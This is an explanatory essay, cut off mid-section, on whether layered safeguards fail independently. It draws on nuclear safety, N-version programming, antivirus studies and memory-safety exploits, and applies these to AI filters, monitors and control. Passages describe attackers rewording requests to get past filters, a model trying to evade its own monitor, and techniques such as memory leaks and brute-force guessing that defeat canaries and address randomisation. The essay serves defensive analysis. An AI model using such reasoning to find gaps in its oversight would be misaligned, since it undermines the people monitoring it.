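# Do stacked safety mechanisms fail independently? Evidence from memory safety and AI safeguards

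## Layered safeguards and the multiplication rule

Defence in depth means placing several imperfect safeguards between a hazard and the harm it could cause, so that when one fails another may still hold. Nuclear plants, airliners, hospitals and computer operating systems rely on it, and AI companies now use it too. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers combining safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards to limit the damage when any one fails.

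How much protection layered safeguards add depends on whether they fail on different occasions or on the same ones. A second safeguard adds no protection against an attack that defeats both.

A layer is one of several safety mechanisms that guard against the same harm. A stack is all the layers that an attack or a harmful action must get past, and one product can have several stacks. For example, a filter that reads chat messages is part of the stack that guards against users asking for dangerous recipes, but it may do nothing to stop an AI agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line) from deleting files nobody asked it to delete.

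### The usual layers around an AI model

The innermost layer is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests. Filters around the model block inputs, outputs or actions. A filter is either a rule or a classifier, which is typically a smaller model that sorts text into acceptable and harmful. An input filter checks a request before the model answers it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. A monitor is a model, program or person that watches an AI system's behaviour and raises an alarm. It may read an agent's commands, its written reasoning or the numerical activity inside the network. A sandbox is a restricted environment meant to limit what a program or agent can reach, such as a virtual machine with no route to the internet. In human review, a person approves risky actions or examines what a monitor has flagged. Reviewers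 cannot keep up with millions of conversations, and people tend to trust a machine's output more than they should.

Refusal training acts on a model's dispositions, while AI control covers safety measures meant to work even if the model is trying to get around them. In a control evaluation, people or models test these measures by playing an AI system that tries to cause harm despite them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) puts monitoring and adversarial testing in a similar category, as measures that reduce harm from systems whose aims only imperfectly match what their developers intended.

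### From battle lines to Swiss cheese

Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, trace defence in depth to military commanders who set up several lines of defence to slow an opponent's advance instead of relying on one strong line. Nuclear engineers had adopted the idea by 1957, when WASH-740, an American study of major accidents at large power reactors, described multiple lines of defence against the release of radioactive material. In an engineering example from Drouin and colleagues, a ship with four reasonably reliable engines is less likely to be left adrift than a ship with one, however much work goes into that one, and mixing types of engine, such as nuclear steam and diesel, lowers the chance further.

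Four diesel engines that draw on the same contaminated fuel all stop together. The bad fuel is a common cause, a single fact, component or condition that makes several layers fail at once.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996) arranges a nuclear plant's protections in five levels, from conservative design that prevents faults to emergency response outside the site. It calls the independence of the levels a key element of the approach, but notes that a fire, flood or earthquake can destroy that independence by both starting an accident and disabling the equipment for dealing with it. Independent levels may not be feasible for a few events, such as the sudden failure of the reactor pressure vessel, so for these the IAEA relies on careful choice of materials, regular inspection and wider safety margins.

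Most people outside the nuclear industry know defence in depth through the Swiss cheese model. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, recount that the psychologist James Reason developed it over about ten years, with considerable influence from the nuclear engineer John Wreathall. In its best-known version, which Reason (2000) set out for doctors in *Human error*, each layer of defence is a slice of cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. A hole in one slice does not normally cause harm. An accident usually requires the holes in many slices to line up briefly, so that a hazard can pass through them all. The International AI Safety Report also uses a Swiss cheese diagram to explain layered AI safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*.

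Reason explains in his text why the holes line up, which the drawing does not show. He distinguishes the slips of people on the spot from latent conditions, which are weaknesses that designers and managers build into an organisation and can lie dormant for years. Understaffing, one of his examples, could weaken several slices at once. His example of the slips is Chernobyl, where the layers did not fail by coincidence, because the operators switched off one safety system after another.

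Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, points out that Reason's 1997 diagram showed causal pathways but the 2000 version did not. Perneger also quizzed 85 people who said they knew the model well and found that they interpreted it quite differently. When asked which changes to the picture would represent safer health care, 89% chose plugging a hole and only 32% chose adding a slice, though both answers fit the model.

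### The arithmetic of ten layers

The multiplication rule is the claim that a stack's failure probability is the product of its layers' failure probabilities, so a stack of *n* layers that each fail with probability *p* fails with probability *p*ⁿ. Lohn (2019), in *Defense in Depth*, derives the rule for computer defences and states that it assumes the layers are statistically independent, meaning that one layer's failure does not change the probability that the next one fails.

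Dung and Mai give the standard example, in which ten layers each fail one time in ten. If the layers fail independently, all ten fail together once in ten billion times. If their failures are perfectly correlated, so that whenever one layer fails the others do too, the stack fails one time in ten, as often as a single layer would.

If ten layers each fail one time in ten, the whole stack fails a billion times more often when their failures are perfectly correlated than when they are independent. Testing each layer alone would not reveal which stack was which, because the individual failure rates are the same. The difference matters when deciding where to spend money, since a single safeguard that fails once in a hundred times is ten times safer than the perfectly correlated stack but a hundred million times less safe than the independent one.

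Real stacks mostly lie somewhere between these extremes. Failures are correlated when layers fail together more often than the multiplication rule predicts, and even a modest correlation can make the actual failure rate far higher than a predicted rate as small as one in ten billion. Safety therefore depends on the joint miss rate, the share of harmful cases that every layer misses. To measure it, a tester has to test all the layers on the same cases and count the ones they all miss.

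### Accidents and attacks

The Swiss cheese picture suits accidents, which get through only if they happen to hit every gap, much better than attacks, in which someone looks for a way through. Perneger observes that the picture draws attention to "randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, similarly contrasts Murphy's computer, on which a program must survive random errors, with "programming Satan's computer", the phrase Anderson and Roger Needham coined for the security engineer's job.

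The difference changes what a failure rate means. If a filter misses one in ten harmful requests in a test, that rate is an average over the requests collected for the test. An adaptive attacker studies the defences and changes the attack to suit them, rather than drawing requests at random from that collection. The attacker keeps whatever worked against the first layer and varies the rest until the request gets past the second layer too. Security then depends on whether any request can get past the whole stack and how much effort it takes to find. If finding one is easy, a low average failure rate gives little assurance.

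A larger number of attackers also makes a breach more likely, even when the layers are independent. Three such layers that each fail one time in ten will let through one attack in a thousand. If a thousand attackers try once each, and their attempts succeed or fail independently of one another, Lohn's formula for many attackers gives about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds.

AI systems face both accidents and attacks. An agent that misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong folder has caused an accident. A user who rewords a request until it passes the filters is attacking the system, and so is a model that tries to evade its own monitor, which is the threat AI control is meant to address. The same stack of safeguards may have to handle all of these, and a failure rate measured on one is a poor guide to the failure rates on the others.

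### Memory errors as a test case

Software security has a long record of how stacked defences perform under attack. A memory error occurs when a program reads or writes memory it should not access. For example, a program might set aside 16 bytes for a name and then copy in a name of 40 bytes. The extra 24 bytes overwrite adjacent memory, which may include data that determines what the program does next. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully can sometimes take control of the program.

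C and C++ programs are prone to these errors because the languages generally leave the programmer to check that each access stays within bounds and that the memory is still in use. CS 161's *Mitigating Memory-Safety Vulnerabilities*, a textbook chapter from a computer security course at Berkeley, notes that languages such as Java, Python and Rust have built-in checks that prevent memory errors. C remains in use because so much existing code is written in it and because programmers believe the safer languages are slower.

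A memory-safety mitigation leaves the error in place and makes it harder to exploit, often by turning a takeover into a crash. Five of them recur in what follows:

- Stack canaries are secret values next to a function's saved control data; if an overflow changes one, the program stops.
- Non-executable memory keeps the processor from running data as if it were code.
- Address randomisation loads parts of a program at unpredictable locations, so that an attacker does not know where to aim.
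- Control-flow integrity checks that the program jumps only to destinations its design allows.
- Memory tagging labels both pieces of memory and the pointers (stored addresses) that refer to them, and reports an error when the labels disagree.

Most of these are old. In *Exploit Mitigations*, a lecture at Stony Brook University, Polychronakis (2023) dates a non-executable stack for Linux to 1997, the first canaries to 1998, the first address randomisation to 2001 and control-flow integrity to 2005. Vendors then deployed them together. The lecture's list of protections in Windows 10, which is not presented as complete, has ten entries, the same number as in Dung and Mai's thought experiment.

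Memory safety has decades of public results on how layered protections hold up against skilled, well-paid attackers, which AI safety mostly lacks. Each new protection prompted a new attack technique, and researchers published both. When a single flaw was no longer enough, attackers began to build exploit chains, which use several flaws in sequence to get past several protections. The comparison with AI is loose in places. For example, a canary check follows an exact rule, whereas a classifier gives a score that can shift with the wording of a sentence. But the question of whether layers fail together is the same, and memory safety has answers to examine.

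### What stacking buys

Stacking can still be a good idea, and Lohn separates two reasons for doing it. The first is to form a blockade, where the defender hopes that no attacker will get past every layer. Independence helps a great deal here. If each layer independently fails one time in ten, the defender needs roughly one extra layer to keep the overall risk the same against ten times as many attackers.

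A defender relying on delay expects every layer to fall eventually and uses the time gained to find the intruder. On Lohn's simple model, the number of layers must exceed the time needed to discover and expel an attacker divided by the time the attacker needs to break one layer. If discovery and expulsion take ten days and each layer holds for one, eleven layers are enough. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) adds a version that measures delay in attempts instead of days, which would suit an AI company that closes an account after a certain number of suspicious requests.

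Barriers that delay an intruder only postpone a theft unless someone is watching and able to act. Gregoire argues in *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* that the barriers around a nuclear site are not independent layers, because they all contribute to detection or delay, and both need a response.

The best argument for stacking comes from memory protections. Non-executable memory stops attackers from running their own code, but they can still reuse code already in the program. Address randomisation hides where that code is. With both in place, as CS 161 explains, the attacker needs one flaw that reveals the layout of memory and another that allows a harmful write. Each protection covers a weakness in the other, and Polychronakis calls non-executable memory highly dependent on randomisation. Lohn's model allows for such pairs, where one defence makes another less likely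 to fail and the multiplication rule is too pessimistic. This benefit disappears when a single flaw allows both the reading and the writing, because that flaw is enough to defeat both protections.

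## How the chance of joint failure is calculated

Non-executable memory and address randomisation protect each other against some flaws, but other flaws defeat both. The same is true of most pairs of safeguards. For two layers, the correlation between their failures is the only extra number needed to correct the estimate obtained by multiplying their individual failure probabilities.

### Two layers and one correction

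In a set of harmful cases, each layer scores 1 for every case it misses and 0 for every case it catches. The first layer's average score is its miss rate, *p*₁, and the second layer's average score is *p*₂. The product of the two scores for a case is 1 only if both layers miss it, so the average product across all cases is the joint miss rate.

The average of a product usually differs from the product of the averages, and the difference is called the covariance. The joint miss rate is therefore *p*₁*p*₂ plus the covariance of the two scores. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) derives the same equation for two programs whose behaviour on every input is known.

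Covariances are hard to compare, because they shrink as the miss rates shrink. The correlation, *ρ*, removes this effect by dividing the covariance by the standard deviations of the two scores. A score that is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)), which gives:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

When *ρ* is zero, the second term disappears and the multiplication rule is right. When *ρ* is positive, the layers fail together more often than the rule predicts, and when it is negative, less often.

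Suppose two layers each miss 10% of harmful cases, and their misses have a correlation of 0.4. The multiplication rule gives a joint miss rate of 1%. Each layer's standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9), or 0.3, so the correlation adds 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 3.6 percentage points, which brings the joint miss rate to 4.6%. Out of 1,000 harmful cases, each layer misses 100 and both miss 46. The second layer therefore catches 54 of the first layer's 100 misses, compared with 90 if the layers failed independently.

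At the same correlation, multiplying the miss rates underestimates joint failure by a larger factor when the layers miss less often. If each of two layers misses one case in a thousand and the correlation is still 0.4, both miss about one case in 2,500. Multiplying gives one in a million, which is too low by a factor of 400. In the example with 10% miss rates, it was too low by a factor of 4.6.

The joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two miss rates, because any case that gets past both layers has got past the better one. This also limits the correlation between the layers' misses. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), a study of filters on AI agents' actions, gives the maximum correlation as √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂)/(*p*₂(1 − *p*₁))), where *p*₁ is the smaller miss rate. For a layer that misses 1% and a layer that misses 10%, the maximum is about 0.30. At this seemingly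 weak correlation, the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses, so it adds no protection.

With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs are not enough to determine the joint miss rate, because stacks with the same pairwise overlaps can differ in how often all their layers miss together. Some researchers, including Yang, convert the joint miss rate of the whole stack into an effective number of independent layers.

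Engineers often account for common causes with a simpler quantity from hardware reliability, the beta factor (*β*). It is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause which also disables its companions. If each of two layers fails with probability *p*, a shared cause disables both with probability *βp*, and each layer fails from its own causes with probability (1 − *β*)*p*. The probability that both fail is therefore roughly *βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

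Two diesel engines that share a fuel supply might each fail to start one time in a thousand, with contaminated fuel causing a tenth of those failures. They would then fail together about once in 10,000 attempts, a hundred times as often as the multiplication rule predicts. Adding a third and a fourth engine on the same fuel would barely change that figure, because nearly all the joint failures come from contaminated fuel, which would stop the added engines too.

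### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The beta factor suits failures caused by a shared part or a shared event. Software engineers found that failures can also be correlated when the components share only the problem they are meant to solve.

In the late 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming as a way to protect critical systems from bugs. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the programs vote on each output. By the mid-1980s, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. The cost of writing everything several times kept the method mostly within safety-critical work, but people have begun to experiment with it again now that language models write code cheaply, according to The Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

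Predictions of the reliability of multi-version programming assumed that programs written independently would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students wrote 27 programs from one specification, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object, and produced 241 yes-or-no results along the way. The researchers told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each finished program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that this check would not remove the mistakes the programs had in common.

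Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already gone through several million tests. They counted a failure whenever any of the 241 results was wrong.

Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the average program failed on about seven tests in 10,000. But on 1,255 tests, two or more programs failed. If they had failed independently at their measured rates, we would expect about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

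One pair of programs reached the upper bound. A program from Virginia failed on 323 tests, and a program from Irvine, 3,000 miles away, also failed on all of them. If the two programs had failed independently at their respective rates, they would probably have had no failures in common.

For a stack of two layers, the most useful figure is the average joint failure rate over all 351 possible pairs. The paper's counts imply that an average pair failed together on about 13 tests in a million, while an average single program failed on about 700. A second program therefore cut failures by a large factor, a little over 50, but the multiplication rule predicts about 1,900.

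Littlewood and colleagues point to a similarly mixed result for sets of three programs that decide by majority vote. On average, these trios were about ten times as reliable as single programs, but results varied so much that some trios were less reliable than some single programs.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is mathematically correct but goes wrong in borderline cases when a computer keeps only a limited number of digits. Others, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot one of the two ways this can happen. That mistake caused one program to fail 231 tests and another to fail 37, and the first also failed all 37 of those. Knight and Leveson found no ambiguity in the specification that would explain such mistakes. When they asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest,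 the answers were "surprisingly similar".

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), the leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the study. They objected that classroom programmers had written the programs through a casual process, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the programs entered the experiment. They also cited a UCLA project in which teams wrote six programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

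In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed far less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. They conceded that one of these comparisons might be unfair, because the UCLA test cases may have been chosen for difficulty. Their better point was that the six-language project had counted identical faults, although quite different faults can make programs fail on the same input and so defeat a voting system. The project had also given its programmers a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, which left them less room to differ.

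The strongest evidence in the reply came from a NASA group led by David Eckhardt, which included one of the critics. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* reports the group's analysis of 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 test cases, which also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. Of the five experiments that Knight and Leveson compare, only theirs and NASA's tested this hypothesis, and both rejected it.

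The critics reasonably argued that the size of the effect could depend on how carefully people work. Nobody had run a controlled comparison of development methods, and Knight and Leveson said that their result came from one small application and might not extend to others. But Knight and Leveson had claimed only that the failures were not independent, and the critics offered no data showing independence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the reliability life-critical systems need, because it would take an impossibly large number of tests.

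### When some cases are harder for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programmers who never communicate can still produce programs that fail together. They imagine the population of all programs that people might write to a given specification. A share *θ*(*x*) of those programs would fail on input *x*. Later authors call this share the difficulty of the input.

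Now pick two programs at random from the population. On any particular input, they fail independently, so both fail with probability *θ*(*x*)². The chance that both fail on an unknown input is the average of *θ*² over all inputs. An average of squares is larger than the square of the average unless all the values are the same, and the difference is the variance. If *p* is the average failure rate, then:

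chance that both fail = *p*² + variance of *θ*

Independence therefore requires every input to be equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications. A low failure rate does not make failures independent, because independence depends on how much the difficulty varies between inputs.

They illustrate the point with two similar coins. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under another 60%, and the two conditions are equally likely. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails together 26% of the time instead of the 25% expected if they were independent. The coins don't affect each other, but the joint chance is higher because both face the same condition on each toss.

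With safeguards the effect can be much larger. Suppose that 90% of harmful cases are easy, and each layer misses 1% of them, while the other 10% are hard, and each layer misses 91% of them. Each layer then misses 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91%, or 10% of all cases. Two layers both miss 0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.91², or 8.3%, and three all miss 7.5%. Ten layers all miss 3.9%, whereas the multiplication rule would give one in ten billion if the layers were independent.

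A case that gets past the first layer is more likely to be hard. In this example, 91% of the cases the first layer misses belong to the hard tenth, and the second layer misses most of those too. The second layer therefore catches only about 17% of what the first layer lets through, even though it catches 90% of harmful cases when tested alone.

Eckhardt and Lee's calculations concern programs that vote. In one hypothetical example, a program fails on average on two of every 10,000 inputs, and even the hardest inputs cause only 10% of the population of programs to fail. If failures were independent, five programs would be enough to bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion. Because some inputs are harder than others, it takes seventeen. Adding voters can make the system worse if some inputs cause more than half of the population to fail. But in a stack where any layer can block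 a harmful action by itself, an extra layer can only lower the joint miss rate, though it may add false alarms.

The model describes averages over a population of mostly hypothetical programs, so a particular pair may do better or worse than the formula predicts. Nor can anyone measure the difficulty of every input, since that would require many independently written programs for the same job. But the model does establish that even if two teams share no code, data or staff, their layers will on average fail together more often than the multiplication rule predicts, as long as some cases are harder than others for both.

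### Designs that find different cases hard

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the builders draw on the same range of methods and so find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop that assumption. If teams have to use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing, each method has its own difficulty function, *θ*A and *θ*B. The chance that a program from each method fails on the same input becomes:

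chance that both fail = *p*A*p*B + covariance of *θ*A and *θ*B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This happens when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, and the two programs then fail together less often than independent programs would.

In the earlier example, both layers had the same hard tenth of cases, and the joint miss rate was 8.3%. If each layer instead has its own hard tenth, with no overlap, each still misses 10% overall. For 80% of cases each layer misses 1%, and for the other 20% one layer misses 91% and the other 1%. The joint miss rate is then 0.19%, about a fifth of what the multiplication rule predicts. If the two hard tenths overlapped only by chance, so that a tenth of one lay inside the other, the joint miss rate would be exactly 1%.

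Testing each layer alone would give 10% in all three situations. A developer might well test the second layer on a fresh sample of harmful cases before adding it, and that test would also give 10%.

It is less clear how often real designs do better than independence. Littlewood and Miller calculated the correlation for two sets of experimental data. Littlewood and colleagues report that it was positive for the Knight and Leveson programs and negative for an experiment in which researchers had deliberately planted errors. They call the negative result rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They conclude more modestly that the inputs that are hard for one method will rarely be exactly those that are hard for another, so using different methods should normally beat using one method twice, as long as the methods are equally good.

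Ranking layers by their individual miss rates is not enough to choose a second layer. A layer that is very different from the first but much weaker can leave the stack more likely to fail than a second layer of the first kind would. Two mediocre layers that complement each other can also outperform the two best ones.

### Antivirus engines in combination

Antivirus products can be used to check these ideas on real defences, because competing companies build them to detect the same threats. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) studied 1,599 malware samples that decoy computers had collected between February and August 2008. They submitted each sample every day for up to 30 days to 32 antivirus engines through VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many products. They left out the six engines that missed more than 10% of submissions, so that very poor products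 would not make the combinations look good.

None of the remaining 26 engines detected every sample on every day. If a detection by any engine in a group counts, 80 of the 325 possible pairs (24.6%) did, as did 52% of groups of three. But 131 of the pairs still missed between 0.1% and 1% of submissions.

The engines' failures were also strongly dependent. No submission got past fifteen engines at once, but at least one got past fourteen. Each of these engines missed fewer than one submission in ten. If they had failed independently, the chance that any given group of fourteen would all miss a given submission would have been less than 1 in 100 trillion. Even with nearly ten million such groups and about 48,000 submissions, the expected number of these joint misses is close to zero. Some files were hard for most engines to detect, at least when the engines first encountered them.

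*Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?* (Cukier, Gashi and colleagues, 2013) repeated the exercise with 922 samples from August 2012 and up to 42 engines, and combined the best 35. The findings broadly agreed with the earlier ones, in that no engine detected every sample and combinations did better than single engines. Some engines also stopped detecting files they had previously caught, possibly because the vendor had removed or merged a detection rule. One engine did this on 139 samples. A joint miss rate can therefore become outdated even if the attacks stay the same.

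Both studies tested only the part of each product that compares files with known malware, and their samples came from a narrow class of attacks. VirusTotal also shares the files it receives with all the vendors, so the vendors were learning partly from the same files, and submitting a sample may have improved detection on later days. Still, the results fit the theory well. A second engine from another company often helped a great deal, and how much it helped depended on the pair.

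### When an attacker picks the cases

The antivirus samples were whatever happened to be circulating. An attacker can instead choose a file to get past two particular engines, and the averages then no longer apply.

In *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, Littlewood and Strigini (2004) argue, against some security engineers, that probability applies to security even though attackers act deliberately. It describes the uncertainty of the defender, who doesn't know what is coming even if the attacker does. The paper applies Littlewood and Miller's equation to a pair of intrusion detectors, which are programs that watch a computer or network for signs of a break-in. The averages are now taken over possible attacks, each weighted by how likely it is to be the next one, and attackers control those weights.

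In the earlier example, two layers struggle with the same tenth of cases, and 8.3% of the ordinary mix gets past both. An attacker who has learned which cases are hard can send only those, and each attempt then passes both layers with probability 0.91 × 0.91, or 83%. This happens even though the layers, and the correlation a tester would measure on the original collection, are unchanged.

Within the hard tenth, the layers in this example fail independently, so a tester who looked only at those cases would measure a correlation of zero. That result could mislead the tester, because independence helps little when each layer misses nine cases in ten.

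Stacked layers catch far more attacks when their weaknesses differ. If a different tenth of cases is hard for each layer, an attacker can pick cases that are hard for the first layer, but the second still catches 99% of them.

| Two layers that each miss 10% of the ordinary mix | Joint miss rate, ordinary mix | Joint miss rate, attacker's best choice of type |
|---|---|---|
| Both find the same tenth of cases hard | 8.3% | 83% |
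| All cases are equally hard | 1% | 1% |
| Each finds a different tenth hard | 0.19% | 0.91% |

Littlewood and Strigini recommend testing detectors separately on each type of attack for this reason. Such tests also give a tighter upper bound on the joint miss rate. For each type, the joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two layers' miss rates, and the overall bound is the average of those smaller rates, weighted by how common each type is. When the two layers' hard tenths do not overlap, the smaller rate is 1% for every type, so the stack misses at most 1% of cases, whatever the correlation within each type. The overall miss rates alone give a bound of 10%. If the attacker changes the mix of types, the joint miss rate still cannot exceed the largest of the smaller rates, as long as the types are the right ones. The bound does not cover kinds of attack that nobody tested.

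Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three ways to keep layers from failing together. Separation gives the layers different power supplies, buildings or development teams. Forced diversity requires different designs, in the hope that their weaknesses will differ. Tailored diversity uses knowledge of those weaknesses to make each layer strongest against the attacks most likely to get past the others. The table shows why tailoring is worth the effort when an attacker is searching for a gap in the layers, but it depends on knowing where the weaknesses are.

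The same defences can be well separated against one threat and hardly at all against another. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which sit at the top of the system that turns names into network addresses. Because the servers are far apart, a flood at one site leaves the other 12 running. An attacker who had to guess a separate password for each server would have 13 times the work. But if all 13 ran software with the same flaw, an attacker who used it to break into one could break into the rest with little extra effort.

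### Many attempts at the same stack

The chance that at least one attack succeeds rises with the number of attempts, whether one attacker tries repeatedly or many attackers try once each. If two independent layers each miss 10% of attacks, a single attempt has a 1% chance of getting past both. The chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Correlation between the layers makes this much worse. At the joint miss rate of 4.6% from the first example, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 99% chance of getting through at least once, and needs only about 15 attempts for an even chance. If the layers have separate hard tenths and the attacker draws from the ordinary mix, the chance over 100 attempts is 17%. A good stack may therefore differ from a poor one mainly in how many attempts it takes to get through, which matters most to a defender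 who relies on delay.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A fixed rule always gives the same answer to the same input, so sending one blocked request a hundred times counts as one attempt. An attacker who varies the request and learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts than the calculation suggests. After the first success, anyone who hears about it is also more likely to succeed. Littlewood and Strigini point out that intruders may exploit a newly discovered hole intensively until the defender closes it. If the layers are fixed rules, the same attack works every time until someone changes one of them.

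## Memory protections that depend on the same secret

Several memory protections use a random value for each run of a program instead of a fixed rule, so an attack prepared for one value fails against the next. *A Review of Memory Errors Exploitation in x86-64* (2020) explains that canaries, address randomisation and their improved versions all add a secret that an attacker must know to bypass them.

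Most of these secrets are stored in the memory of the program they protect, so a memory error may let an attacker read them instead of guessing. Engineers can calculate the odds of guessing each secret, but multiplying those odds can therefore overstate the combined protection.

### What each protection hides

A program's call stack stores each running function's variables and the address to return to when the function finishes. The compiler puts a value called a canary between the variables and the return address. An overflow that runs from the variables into the return address has to cross the canary, so the program checks that the canary is unchanged before using the address. On a 32-bit machine, the canary usually has 24 random bits, which allow about 16.8 million possible values. The remaining byte is always zero to stop functions that copy text. On a 64-bit machine, the canary has 56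 random bits. An attacker who knows the value can overwrite the canary with an identical copy, and the program then fails to detect the overflow, as CS 161 notes.

The secret in address randomisation is where each region of memory begins. The system doesn't check guesses, but a wrong one usually sends the program to a useless address, where it crashes. Some 32-bit systems have only about 16 bits of randomness, or 65,536 possible positions, while 64-bit systems have room for far more. Because only the starting point is random, everything inside a region normally stays the same distance apart, so one leaked address can be enough to locate the rest.

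Apple devices, Android and Windows on Arm use pointer authentication, a feature of Arm processors. A pointer takes up 64 bits, but a memory address doesn't need all of them. The processor fills some of the spare bits with a short code, which it computes from the address, a secret key and a value describing the context in which the program will use the pointer. Before the program follows the pointer, the processor computes the code again and rejects the pointer if the codes differ. The code is only 7 to 16 bits long (Iravani, Peri and colleagues, 2026, *LIPPEN*), so an attacker needs at most 65,536 guesses.

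An attacker who can read a program's memory does less damage to pointer authentication than to the other three protections, because ordinary programs can't access the key and the code for one address doesn't reveal the code for another. The attacker can still reuse a pointer that already carries a valid code wherever the program expects the same context value. *ROLoad-PMP* (2026), a proposal for protecting kernels and firmware, makes this point and adds that pointer authentication relies on the operating system's kernel to guard the key. It therefore doesn't suit simple devices that run everything at one privilege level.

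Memory tagging, also an Arm feature, gives every 16 bytes of memory a 4-bit tag and stores a matching tag in the spare bits of each pointer. The processor compares the tags whenever the program uses the pointer. Software that allocates memory usually picks the tags at random, so a stray access has a one in sixteen chance of finding a matching tag. That makes the tag a weak secret, but a wrong guess normally crashes the program and may alert an administrator. An attacker who knows the tags can wait for a match and avoid the crash.

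Tags and authentication codes also use the same spare bits. Iravani and colleagues point out that a processor using both has to shorten the authentication code, so adding tags makes the code easier to guess.

### One leak, two secrets

Suppose one layer has a secret with 2¹⁶ possible values and another has a secret with 2⁸. An attacker who can guess them separately needs at most 65,536 guesses for the first and 256 for the second. If the attacker has to get both right in the same attempt, and a failure doesn't reveal which guess was wrong, it is correct to multiply the two numbers, which gives about 16.8 million combinations.

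If the attacker can find the secrets one at a time, the guess counts are added rather than multiplied, and 65,792 guesses are enough. If a flaw reveals the larger secret, the attacker needs at most 256 guesses, and if it reveals both, the first attempt succeeds.

Memory disclosure is therefore a common cause of failure, like the contaminated fuel that stops several engines. Suppose one attacker in 100 has a flaw that reveals both secrets, and the rest get a single blind guess. The first layer then fails about 1.0% of the time and the second about 1.4%. Multiplying those rates, as if the failures were independent, gives one joint failure in about 7,200 attacks. The actual rate is one in 100, because nearly every joint failure comes from the leak. Giving both layers much longer secrets would barely change that rate.

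*Breaking the memory secrecy assumption* (Strackx, Younan and colleagues, 2009) demonstrated such a leak. At the time, the usual example of a flaw that revealed memory was a mistake in how programs format text for printing. These mistakes had become rare, with only 24 listed in the US National Vulnerability Database in 2008, compared with 563 buffer overflows. The paper drew attention to another kind of flaw, the buffer over-read, in which a program reads past the end of a piece of data and sends out whatever lies beyond.

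Researchers wrote a small server program containing both an over-read and an overflow, and ran it on an emulated Arm machine with canaries and address randomisation switched on. A single over-read returned the canary and an address from the call stack, enough to defeat both protections. The designers of those protections had assumed that attackers could not read memory.

An earlier improvement to canaries had made this leak easier. It moved buffers next to the canary so that an overflow could not alter a function's pointers, but an over-read would then reach the canary first.

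Strackx and colleagues acknowledge that the demonstration program was somewhat artificial because it had both flaws in one function. But once the attacker could read memory, getting past both protections took no more work than getting past either one.

An attacker may not need two flaws. *Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2014) explains that attackers can use any type of memory error to leak memory contents, and it calls information leaks "the fundamental attack vector against all probabilistic techniques". Browsers are especially exposed because they run scripts from websites, and a malicious script can use a leaked address immediately.

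### Guessing against a server that restarts

Attackers don't need a leak if the program lets them keep guessing. Shacham, Page and colleagues (2004), in *On the Effectiveness of Address-Space Randomization*, tested this on the Apache web server. They added an overflow modelled on a real one in an Oracle module, and ran the server on 32-bit Linux with address randomisation and non-executable memory. In ten trials, their attack took 216 seconds on average to gain control, with a range of 29 to 810 seconds.

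The system randomised the position of the call stack by 24 bits and the position of shared libraries by 16. An attacker who had to guess both at once would face 2⁴⁰ combinations, and one who could guess them one at a time would face about 2²⁵. Shacham and colleagues found an attack that needed only the position of the libraries, which left 2¹⁶ possibilities.

Crashes didn't hinder the attacker much either. Apache handles connections in child processes, which are copies of a parent process. When a child crashed, the parent replaced it with another that had the same memory layout. Each failed guess therefore ruled out one possibility, and the attack needed 32,768 guesses on average.

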